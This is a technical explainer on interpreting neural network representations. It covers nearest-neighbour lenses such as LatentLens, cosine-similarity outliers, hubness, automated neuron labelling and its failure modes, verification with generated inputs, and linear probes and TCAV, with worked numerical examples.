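A vocabulary has one entry for "bank" and none for "a muddy bank", so LatentLens replaces it with vectors that the model computed for words in sentences. Krojer and colleagues ran their 2.99 million captions through each language model and stored vectors from eight layers, keeping at most 20 per token at each layer. They then compared an image patch's vector with the stored vectors from all eight layers. For a patch of a church tower, the search could return the word "clocks" from the caption "large tower with clocks".

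| Method | Reference vectors | Score | What the list contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | One for each token the model can read | Cosine | Tokens with similar input vectors |
| Logit lens | One for each token the model can output | Inner product | Tokens the model would predict if it stopped at this layer |
| Jacobian lens | Output vectors adjusted to the layer | Inner product | Tokens that the vector tends to make likelier, now or later |
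| LatentLens | Words in captions, from several layers | Cosine | Words together with their sentences |

The researchers tested 15 vision-language models. They built nine by connecting each of three language models to each of three image encoders, training only the small network in between. The other six were existing models with up to 72 billion parameters. LatentLens found a suitable word for 68% of patches, against 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens.

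Those percentages rely on GPT-5's judgements. The researchers rated some of the same cases themselves, and GPT-5 matched their majority verdict in 84% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement.

The methods score differently partly because their reference vectors come from different stages of the language model. Patch vectors at the first layer were most similar to text vectors from the middle of the model, often layer 8 or 16. The embedding lens compares patch vectors with vectors that the model has not yet processed. The logit lens compares them with vectors suited to the model's last layer, and it did much better near the end of most models than at the start. Either lens can therefore score low on patch vectors that are easy to interpret, because the analyst used the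 wrong reference vectors.

### When one coordinate decides the answer

Cosine similarity adds up one term per coordinate, so a coordinate with very large values can outweigh all the others. Take three invented vectors:

- dog = (3, 0, 10)
- cat = (3, 1, 2)
- flamingo = (0, 3, 10)

Suppose the first coordinate is high for furry animals, the second is higher for animals that can climb or fly, and the third has nothing to do with animals.

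cos(dog, flamingo) = (0 + 0 + 100) / (10.44 × 10.44) = 0.92

cos(dog, cat) = (9 + 0 + 20) / (10.44 × 3.74) = 0.74

The flamingo is the dog's nearest neighbour, and its score comes entirely from the third coordinate. Without that coordinate, the dog is (3, 0), the cat is (3, 1) and the flamingo is (0, 3), so the cat's similarity to the dog rises to 0.95 and the flamingo's falls to 0.

Timkey and van Schijndel found coordinates like this in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models whose vectors each have 768 numbers. They averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for about 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged close to zero.

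Removing the top coordinate from XLNet's last layer almost completely changed which pairs were similar. The similarities computed without it explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. For Word2Vec, where no coordinate dominates, the figure was 99.8%.

To check whether these coordinates' influence on cosine similarity was justified, Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates made almost no difference. Their values were closely tied to full stops and to the first position in the text, so raw cosine similarity could make two tokens neighbours because both opened a passage.

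The mismatch was smaller in BERT. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) cites earlier work in which removing outlier coordinates damaged that model, so an analyst who drops a dominant coordinate may be removing something the network uses.

Parupudi also examined when the problem arises in newer models. The study compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, including language models with seven billion parameters, and checked the scores against labels for pairs of sentences. On the ten encoders whose variance was spread fairly evenly over many directions, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation with the labels. On the other nine, whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055 on average. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average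 cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

### Centring, rescaling and ranking

Several simple remedies exist, and each changes the example in a different way.

**Centring** subtracts the average vector from every vector. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) centres the vectors of 5,000 nouns in eight language models, because a direction common to all of them can otherwise dominate the cosine. In the animal example the average is (2, 1.33, 7.33). Subtracting it still leaves the flamingo as the nearest neighbour, with a cosine of 0.25 against −0.75 for the cat, because the third coordinate varies far more than the others. Timkey and van Schijndel found the same problem in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

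**Standardising** subtracts the average and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate varies equally. The cat is now the nearer neighbour, with a cosine similarity of −0.09 against −0.64. Both values are negative because the average comes from only three vectors, whereas a real analysis would use thousands. Standardising brought cosine similarity closest to human judgements of word similarity among the remedies that Timkey and van Schijndel compared.

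**Removing dominant directions** works even when large variation is spread across several coordinates. The analyst finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and subtracts each vector's component along them. Parupudi removed ten of these directions from each of the nine encoders with concentrated variance, and the correlation between cosine and the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions instead left the other measures with almost all of their advantage over cosine, so the gain did not come simply from having fewer dimensions. On the ten well-spread encoders, removing the main directions lowered the correlation by 0.014 because those directions carried useful information.

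**Rank measures** replace each number with its position when the vector's coordinates are sorted by size, so how far the largest coordinate exceeds the others has no effect. With only three coordinates, cat and flamingo tie, each having a rank correlation of 0.5 with dog, but with 768 coordinates, any single one has little influence. On the encoders with concentrated variance, rank correlation alone gained 0.053 over cosine, nearly as much as using the best measure for each case.

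None of these corrections is always right, so an analyst should first check how concentrated the variance is. Parupudi measured the most variable coordinate's share of the total variance, and treated an encoder as concentrated if that share was above 1%. In the animal example it is 80%. However, Parupudi, like Timkey and van Schijndel, judged corrections by how well the results agreed with people. A network might group inputs in ways that people find odd, and choosing a correction because its neighbours look sensible could hide that.

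### Vectors that are close to everything

Some stored vectors appear among the neighbours of a great many unrelated queries. Researchers call them hubs. To measure this, an analyst can count how often each vector x is among the k nearest neighbours of the others:

O_k(x) = the number of vectors y with x in N_k(y)

Every vector has k neighbours, so the average of O_k is k. If a few vectors have counts far above k, many others must have counts below it, and a search never returns some of them, even if they would have given a good description.

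Salvy and colleagues explain hubs using random vectors with independent coordinates. In high dimensions, two such vectors x and y are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is close to ‖x‖² + ‖y‖². If a query has squared length 100 and two stored vectors have squared lengths 95 and 105, their squared distances from the query are about 195 and 205. The shorter vector is nearer to this query and to almost every other query, whatever either vector represents.

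Cosine similarity ignores length, which removes this cause of hubs. But Salvy and colleagues note that hubs also appear wherever vectors are denser in some regions than in others, because neighbours tend to lie towards the denser region. Scaling all vectors to the same length does not generally remove this second cause.

Hubs also affected LatentLens. In the original results, only 33 to 35% of patches had a suitable word in two large models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, compared with an average of 68% over all 15 models. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the sharp drops at some layers of these two models and of Qwen2-VL-7B to a few caption vectors that had become the nearest neighbours of most patches, whatever the picture showed. Standardising the image and text vectors separately removed these hubs, and the share of patches with a suitable word then stayed at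 roughly 50 to 80% across all layers. The original average was therefore probably too low.

Nielsen and colleagues found that hubs of this harmful kind generally appear when researchers compare language models' internal vectors by distance. They recommend always combining such comparisons with a method that reduces hubs. The correction from image retrieval is one option. It computes μ_j, the average distance from stored vector j to its own nearest neighbours, and ranks the stored vectors by

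d′(h, r_j) = d(h, r_j) / √μ_j

A hub usually has many vectors close to it, so its μ_j is small and the correction increases its distance relative to other vectors. Suppose a hub lies at distance 1.0 from the query and has μ = 0.64, while another vector lies at 1.1 and has μ = 1.21. The corrected distances are 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25 and 1.1 / 1.1 = 1.0, so the other vector is now nearer. Salvy and colleagues compared several corrections on 17 combinations of dataset and encoder. Repeating this correction until the μ values evened out reduced hubs the most in all 17.

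### When the bank has no good match

A nearest-neighbour search always returns k results, even if nothing in the bank resembles the query. If the bank in the animal example held only the flamingo, the dog's nearest neighbour would be the flamingo under any measure. The score can show that the match is poor, as it does here when the third coordinate is removed and the score is 0.

No fixed cut-off will work for every model. In the middle layers of some of the models that Krojer and colleagues studied, the best scores formed two clusters, one at 0.15 to 0.2 and another at 0.35 to 0.4. A score of 0.3 would be high for the first cluster and low for the second. A score is more informative when compared with those of other queries at the same layer, including some whose matches are known to be good or bad.

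Krojer and colleagues used captions of everyday scenes, and they warn that specialised scientific images and non-Western settings may get poorer descriptions. They also tested smaller banks on three models. On average, 71.6% of patches had a suitable word with the full bank, 67.3% with a random 1% of it, and 58.4% with 0.1%. An analyst can therefore start with a small bank such as the 1% sample, which took up about 250 megabytes instead of 26 gigabytes.

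The small loss also reflects how lenient the test is. A patch of a belfry passes whether the best match is "belfry" or "building", so the descriptions can become vaguer while the score stays almost the same. A random sample also covers much the same range of subjects as the full bank. A bank of any size would fail on belfries if it left out every picture of a building. Models trained to put vectors into words don't depend on a stored sentence in the same way.

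### Themes that readers supply

People and language models are both good at finding something in common between five words. Krojer and colleagues first considered giving their judge the full captions, but it tended to infer connections that might not exist, so they gave it only the matching words.

Even so, some patches pass by luck. After 100 of one model's 12,000 training steps, the network connecting images to language had learned almost nothing, yet about 12% of patches still had a suitable word among the five. If each word has an independent chance p of fitting, then 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.12, so a chance of about 2.5% per word is enough to produce this result. The fully trained model reached 71%, so luck explains only a small part of that result, but it could explain most of a result of 15 or 20%.

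Neighbours can also share a theme that doesn't explain why they match. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a patch all come from captions about kitchens. The vectors might be close because they represent kitchens, or because all five words are plural nouns at the end of a caption. To test this, the analyst can look for captions about kitchens with a different structure, and for plural nouns at the end of captions about other subjects. If the first group is no more similar to the patch than the average caption, and the second is as similar as the original five, the kitchen theme doesn't explain the match.

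### Similar in what respect

Cosine similarity reduces every way two vectors can resemble each other to one number. In the earlier example, "dogs jump" was almost equally similar to "dogs" and "jump". Both are close neighbours, but for different reasons, so an analyst who looked for something the two words have in common would find nothing useful.

Some evidence links this overall similarity to how models behave. For each of the 5,000 nouns, Schiekiera and colleagues had eight language models choose the two most related words from sets of 16. Nouns that led to similar choices also tended to have similar vectors. The choices helped predict the vectors' similarities for held-out nouns, even after the researchers accounted for older word vectors and the average of the other models. But words can be related in different ways. "Dog" is related to "cat" because both are pets, and to "leash" because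 a leash goes on a dog.

Suppose the nearest neighbours of a vector for "Paris" are "London", "Rome" and "Madrid". The vector could represent capitals, European cities, tourist destinations or place names, and the list fits all four. Adding "Ottawa" and "Lyon" to the bank helps, since Ottawa is a capital outside Europe and Lyon is a European city but not a capital. If "Ottawa" scores much higher than "Lyon", being a capital probably matters more to the similarity than being in Europe. Two words are too few to settle it, because the cities also differ in other ways, such as language and size. A convincing comparison would need many capitals and many other cities, matched as closely as possible in everything else.

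## Labelling a unit from the inputs that activate it

A vector's nearest neighbours reflect everything in the vector at once, but a unit gives only one number per input. An analyst can therefore sort the reference inputs by that number and look for what the top ones have in common. Most methods of labelling units use these highest-activating inputs, whether a person looks at a few pictures or a language model describes every neuron in a network.

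### Reading the whole range of activations

In a language model, the analyst ranks tokens by the unit's activation and reads the highest-ranking ones with the surrounding text. In a convolutional image network, the unit produces a grid of values for each image, one per patch, called an activation map. The analyst can rank images by the average or maximum of this map.

Suppose a unit is active on 2,000 of 10,000 images, and the 20 that activate it most strongly all show zebras. The obvious label is "zebra". To check it, the analyst divides the 2,000 images into bands by activation strength and looks at 20 random images from each band.

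| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Images in the band | Zebras among 20 sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | 40 | 20 |
| 50 to 75% | 300 | 12 |
| Below 50% | 1,660 | 3 |

Scaling up the samples gives about 469 zebra images (40 + 180 + 249), or 23% of those that activate the unit. If the other images show striped shirts and window blinds, "stripes" is a better label. If they have nothing visible in common, "zebra" describes only the strongest activations.

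### How well people predict a unit's response

A label or a set of examples is useful if it lets someone predict how the unit will respond to a new input. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with units from InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. The examples were photographs in some trials and synthetic feature visualizations in others. An algorithm produces these visualizations by repeatedly adjusting an image to raise the unit's activation.

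In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The results surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how many examples people saw. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. Showing more images helped, and so did adding weakly activating ones, which can rule out features they share with the strongly activating images. People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't.

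The test behind these results was easy because one of the two new photographs always came from the top of the unit's range and the other from the bottom. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran this easy version on 767 units from nine image models, collecting more than 130,000 responses, before making the test harder. Accuracy with photographs on the easy version was around 80% for all the models, and none of the newer ones was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

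For two of the models, they then kept the examples the same but replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. Accuracy dropped further at the 95th percentile. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict at these lower percentiles. The activations also tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so there was no sign that the strongest ones reflected a different kind of behaviour. An analyst who looks only at the top images can therefore arrive at a convincing label that explains little of the unit's response to most inputs.

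Human tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) had already labelled units automatically by comparing each unit's activation map with images in which people had marked where concepts appear. Its dataset, Broden, combines several earlier collections and covers objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

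1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image, and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, compare the active pixels with the pixels that carry the concept's label.
5. Keep the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

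The score is intersection over union, or IoU. If M is the set of active pixels over the whole dataset and L is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, then

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Suppose a unit has 1,000 active pixels, 1,500 pixels show water, and 400 pixels are in both groups. The union contains 1,000 + 1,500 − 400 = 2,100 pixels, so the IoU is 400 / 2,100, or 0.19. The unit counts as a water detector, although 60% of its active pixels are not water and it misses 73% of the water.

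The 0.04 cut-off is far more lenient than that. With the same totals, an overlap of 97 pixels would be enough, so more than 90% of the active pixels could lie elsewhere. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off altered the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking. The cut-off is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to deciding whether one label is right.

A low score does not always mean a poor match either. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colours, so a colour covers about 9% of pixels on average. A unit active on 0.5% of pixels cannot score more than about 0.055 for such a colour, even if every active pixel is that colour.

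Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, to recognise places, then asked people to check the labels on its units. They considered only units for which people had already agreed on a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because the Broden dataset had too few suitable colours and textures.

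"Network Dissection" also tested whether it makes sense to label single neurons, by applying a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation mixes the units without losing any information, but the number of distinct concepts that the method found fell by 80%. In this network, at least, single neurons matched people's concepts much better than arbitrary directions did.

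### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection gives each unit a single concept from a fixed list. It labelled one unit in a scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical combinations of concepts instead and found that the unit responds to sports fields, except football fields. Their formula joined "bullring" with pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several others, and had an IoU of 0.17.

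There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. The search starts with the ten best single concepts. It extends each one with every other concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT, and keeps the ten best results. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. Beam search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this problem by splitting the IoU into smaller quantities that can be analysed separately.

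In the water example, suppose another 500 pixels show ice and 300 of them are active. For "water OR ice", the overlap is 400 + 300 = 700 pixels and the union is 1,000 + 2,000 − 700 = 2,300, so the IoU rises from 0.19 to 0.30.

Ice is a good addition, but a much worse one would also have raised the score. If a new concept does not overlap with water, adding it with OR raises the IoU whenever

s / (c − s) > IoU

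where c is the number of pixels showing the new concept and s is the number of those that are active. At an IoU of 0.19, it is enough for slightly more than 16% of the new concept's pixels to be active. Longer formulas can therefore score better by collecting weakly related concepts.

Mu and Andreas studied 512 units and found that the average IoU rose from 0.059 when they labelled each unit with one concept to 0.099 when they used a formula of up to ten. They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. A formula can list these unrelated concepts instead of naming only one.

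The method also works on text. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, using the presence of particular words as concepts. One neuron responded when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction", a crude shortcut that happens to work on the training data. The better a neuron's formula fit, the less accurate this network tended to be when the neuron was active (correlation −0.60), so a clear label does not mean that a neuron helps the network answer correctly.

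### Labels without annotated pixels

Both methods apply mainly to convolutional neurons, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, and need a dataset in which people have marked the concepts. Annotating pixels is slow, and each new concept requires more annotation. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this annotation by using CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors.

CLIP-Dissect needs a collection of images without labels and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. It uses CLIP to score how well every word fits every image. It then records the unit's average activation on each image and chooses the word whose scores best match those activations. Cosine similarity works poorly as the measure of this match, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the unit. The best of the four measures tested gives most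 weight to images that strongly activate the unit, and penalises words that fit images in general.

Neurons in a classifier's final layer can be used to test labelling methods, because each one stands for a known class. In a network trained to recognise places, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name for 58% of the 267 final-layer neurons whose class names were in Broden, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. Neurons in earlier layers have no known correct labels. When Oikarinen and Weng had people rate descriptions of 500 random neurons, the raters judged 65.5% of the descriptions a good match on average.

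Even a list of 20,000 words has no entry for "grass near animals". *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes short phrases instead of choosing words from a list. The researchers collected 15 highly activating images for each of about 20,000 units from seven image networks, with the active regions marked. Three people per unit described what the regions had in common. The researchers then trained an image-captioning model and a small language model on these 60,000 descriptions.

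MILAN searches for the description d with the highest score:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the unit's set of image regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe them as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit. The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that suit almost anything, and λ, which the researchers set to 0.2, controls how strongly. Suppose "animal" has p(d | E) = 0.30 and p(d) = 0.20, while "zebra" has 0.25 and 0.01. "Animal" would score higher without the second term, but with it "animal" scores −0.88 and "zebra" −0.47, using natural logarithms, so MILAN labels the unit "zebra".

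MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than the labels of either earlier method. On an AlexNet excluded from its training, MILAN scored 0.38 on an automatic measure of text similarity, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection and 0.01 for logical formulas. MILAN still made mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes, and sometimes gave only vague phrases like "similar color patterns".

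### Descriptions written by language models

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) applied the idea to text. They used GPT-4 in three steps to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model.

1. Explain: GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation of each token, and writes a short description.
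2. Simulate: GPT-4 reads the description and other passages without their activations, and estimates the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Score: a program computes the correlation between the estimated and actual activations.

According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the passages in the first step were the top 20 out of 50,000. Many neurons are rarely active, so a random sample might contain no activations. The researchers therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top and random passages.

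Suppose that a neuron responds to "Monday" but to no other day, and that GPT-4 describes it as responding to "days of the week". On the text "closed Monday and Thursday", the neuron's activations are 0, 9, 0 and 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0 and 10, so the correlation is 0.58. On "closed Monday and tomorrow", the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the correlation is 1. The description is wrong, but it lowers the correlation only on the text that contains another day.

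Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the project reports that more than 1,000 neurons had scores of at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

The team also tried changing the unit to fit the description. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to match the description better, and repeated both steps. In one layer, directions found this way scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for neurons. Part of this gain is expected because the procedure selects directions that score well.

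Later pipelines labelled the features of sparse autoencoders. Cost became a bigger concern because a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. EleutherAI, a research organisation, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000.

### How labels go wrong

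In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description, then put these into sentences and measured whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

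On average, a neuron activated on only 64% of the phrases that fitted its description. Many labels were therefore too broad. One neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another. The original score seldom detects this error because it uses only five strongly activating passages and five random ones.

The labels were also often too narrow, covering only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. A neuron labelled "color-related words" also activated in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. MILAN's description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes similarly omitted the cupcakes. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) points out that CLIP-Dissect can return "zebra" when the unit responds to stripes. Every zebra would then seem to confirm the label, and only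 other striped things could show that it is too narrow.

The right concept is sometimes missing from the list. Mu and Andreas found a unit whose best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". To a person looking at the images, the unit seemed to respond to vertical rails, which Broden does not include. The formula is reasonable given that vocabulary, but it would not lead anyone to expect a response to prison bars. Dalal and colleagues note that common English words leave similar gaps in specialised fields such as genetics and medical diagnosis. Free-text descriptions avoid fixed lists, but the model that writes them still has to recognise the concept.

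A label can also describe only the strongest activations. Network Dissection's threshold discards 99.5% of positions before comparing the rest with concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) replaces the single threshold with several activation ranges, each with a lower and an upper limit, and finds a formula for each range. In the zebra example, the top range might get "zebra" and the middle one "zebra OR shirt OR blind". The lower ranges may not have clear labels, because weak activations can be ambiguous.

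### Testing a label on new inputs

Many of these errors go undetected because the same reference data are used both to choose the label and to check it. Several later methods collect or create new inputs to test a label, including two that Atkinson and Feucht describe, SASC and MAIA. SASC has a language model summarise the short phrases that activate a unit most. The model then writes new text to fit the summary, and SASC measures how much more strongly the unit responds to it than to unrelated text. In a test on artificial units with known meanings, SASC recovered 88% of the right descriptions. MAIA, an agent for image networks, can generate or edit pictures, measure the unit's response, and use the result to plan its next experiment. The agents that wrote the 2026 neuron descriptions worked in a similar way.

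Dalal and colleagues studied 64 neurons in a network that classifies scenes. For each neuron, they collected images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and others that reached at most 20%. An automated reasoning program then searched about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for one that fitted the first group but not the second. They searched Google Images for the resulting label and ran the new pictures through the network.

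One neuron, labelled "cross walk", activated on 165 of 186 new crosswalk pictures (88.7%), but also on 28.9% of pictures found with other labels. If 1% of the images in a collection show crosswalks, the neuron would activate on 0.887% of the collection that shows crosswalks and about 28.6% that doesn't, so only 3% of the images that activate it would show a crosswalk. The label fits strong activations better, since the neuron's average value was 4.17 on crosswalk pictures and 0.67 on the others.

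Dalal and colleagues counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures of the labelled concept activated the neuron, regardless of how many other pictures also did. Their method produced 19 different confirmed labels, compared with 14 from GPT-4 and five from CLIP-Dissect. A neuron that is active on nearly everything would pass with any label. "Building" passed for one neuron, but that neuron's responses to buildings and to other pictures did not differ significantly in a further test.

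A method from March 2026 generates its test images. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, call it SIEVE.

1. Select neurons whose activation at the 99th percentile is much higher than their median activation, and take the 20 images that activate each one most.
2. Crop these images to the active region and group similar crops together, since one neuron may respond to several things.
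3. Use CLIP to choose the two best-fitting concepts for each group.
4. Have an image generator draw pictures of each concept, and measure how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the reference images do.

For one neuron in an image classifier, the third step produced two concepts that both looked plausible from the images that activated it most: "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the generated images of beards activated the neuron, compared with 98% of those of curly coats, so SIEVE rejected the beard concept.

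On the image classifier ResNet-50, an average of 86% of the pictures generated from SIEVE's labels activated the neurons they described, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect. But SIEVE's figure was calculated after a verification step that discards every label scoring below the initial average. If four labels had rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, dropping the two below the average of 0.5 would raise it to 0.8 without improving any label. With the verification step turned off, SIEVE's average was 73%, still well above CLIP-Dissect's, though SIEVE had already left out neurons without a clear preference.

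Generated images also have to resemble the network's usual inputs. For a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's average fell to 75%, partly because the generated images differed from real aerial views in perspective and texture.

Pictures generated from a label cannot show that the label is too narrow, and neither can the texts that a model wrote to test the 2026 neuron descriptions. To find that error, the analyst also has to test the unit on pictures that the label excludes, such as smooth coats and fur hats for "curly dense coat".

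## Testing for a chosen concept with a probe

To use a probe, a researcher first chooses a concept, such as "past tense" or "harmful request", and then trains the probe to predict it. Labelling goes in the opposite order, starting with a unit and then looking for a concept that fits it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

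### Training and testing a probe

1. Collect positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which do not.
2. Run them all through the network and store one layer's activation vector for each.
3. Fit a regularised logistic regression that separates the two groups.
4. Test it on held-out examples, preferably from a different source.
5. Repeat the procedure for the other layers.

Logistic regression turns an activation vector h(x) into a probability that x shows the concept:

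p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The first part is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The second part, the regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ controls how strongly.

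In the earlier example with vectors of two numbers, "dogs" was [2.0, −0.3], "jump" was [0.6, 1.8] and "dogs jump" was [2.6, 1.5]. A probe for "dogs" with w = (3, −1) and b = −3.15 gives a probability of 0.96 for both "dogs" and "dogs jump", and 0.04 for "jump". The direction of w differs slightly from that of the "dogs" vector because w is perpendicular to "jump", so adding "jump" does not change the probability. A probe finds a direction that separates the examples, which may not be the direction the network adds when the concept is present.

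The negative examples partly determine which concept the probe finds. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negatives are all names of other people, the probe may respond to anything political, such as "The Democratic Party". If they are random words, it may respond to any person's name. Using both kinds of negatives makes either mistake less likely.

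Testing on a different source matters because a probe can learn quirks of its training dataset. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained probes on Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection, and found that they did not work well on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They then built their own examples for two concepts and compared probe accuracy across the layers of an image classifier. Accuracy for "snakes" rose steadily with depth, perhaps because several of the network's output classes are snakes. Accuracy for a boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one was highest in the middle layers. The second result is less certain because the test set had only 20 images, so each one changed the accuracy by five percentage points.

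### How few neurons are enough

An ordinary probe can give weight to every neuron in a layer. In sparse probing, Gurnee and colleagues limited the probe to k neurons. There are nearly 10¹⁶ ways to choose five neurons out of 4,096, so trying them all is impractical. For small k, they used an optimisation method that can provably find the best set within a shortlist of promising neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and retrained it, repeating this until only k neurons remained.

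"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" used probes limited to k neurons to test for more than 100 features of text in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With k = 1, the probe identifies the single neuron that best predicts a concept. One such neuron was active almost only on French text, apart from French names and similar words in other languages. Setting such a neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, which has over 40 times as many neurons.

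Precision and recall help to interpret a neuron found this way. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that the probe flags. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the concept, or to several things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, as with a neuron that seemed to detect verbs but turned out not to respond to passive verbs.

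Both measures depend on the test data. One neuron scored above 0.95 on a combination of precision and recall for titles of scientific papers, even though titles made up less than half of its activations in the raw counts. The rest were section headings, which were so rare among the negative examples that they hardly affected the score.

When a probe needs several neurons to detect a concept, the reason can be hard to determine. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but whose sum separated "social security" from nearly everything else. Superposition would produce this pattern. A probe for "athlete" might instead need several neurons because the model has one for each sport. Researchers can check for this, since only one of those neurons would be active for any given athlete.

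### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

The weights of a linear probe also give a direction that can be used to study the network's output. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) train a linear classifier to separate pictures of a concept, such as striped objects, from random pictures. They scale the classifier's weight vector, called the concept activation vector v, to length 1. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to train the classifier.

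Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures whether moving an activation vector slightly in this direction would raise the score of a class. Let z_k(h) be the network's score for class k, written as a function of the activation vector h. The directional derivative is

S_k(x) = lim (ε→0) [z_k(h(x) + εv) − z_k(h(x))] / ε = ∇z_k(h(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this is positive:

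TCAV = (number of inputs x in class k with S_k(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in class k)

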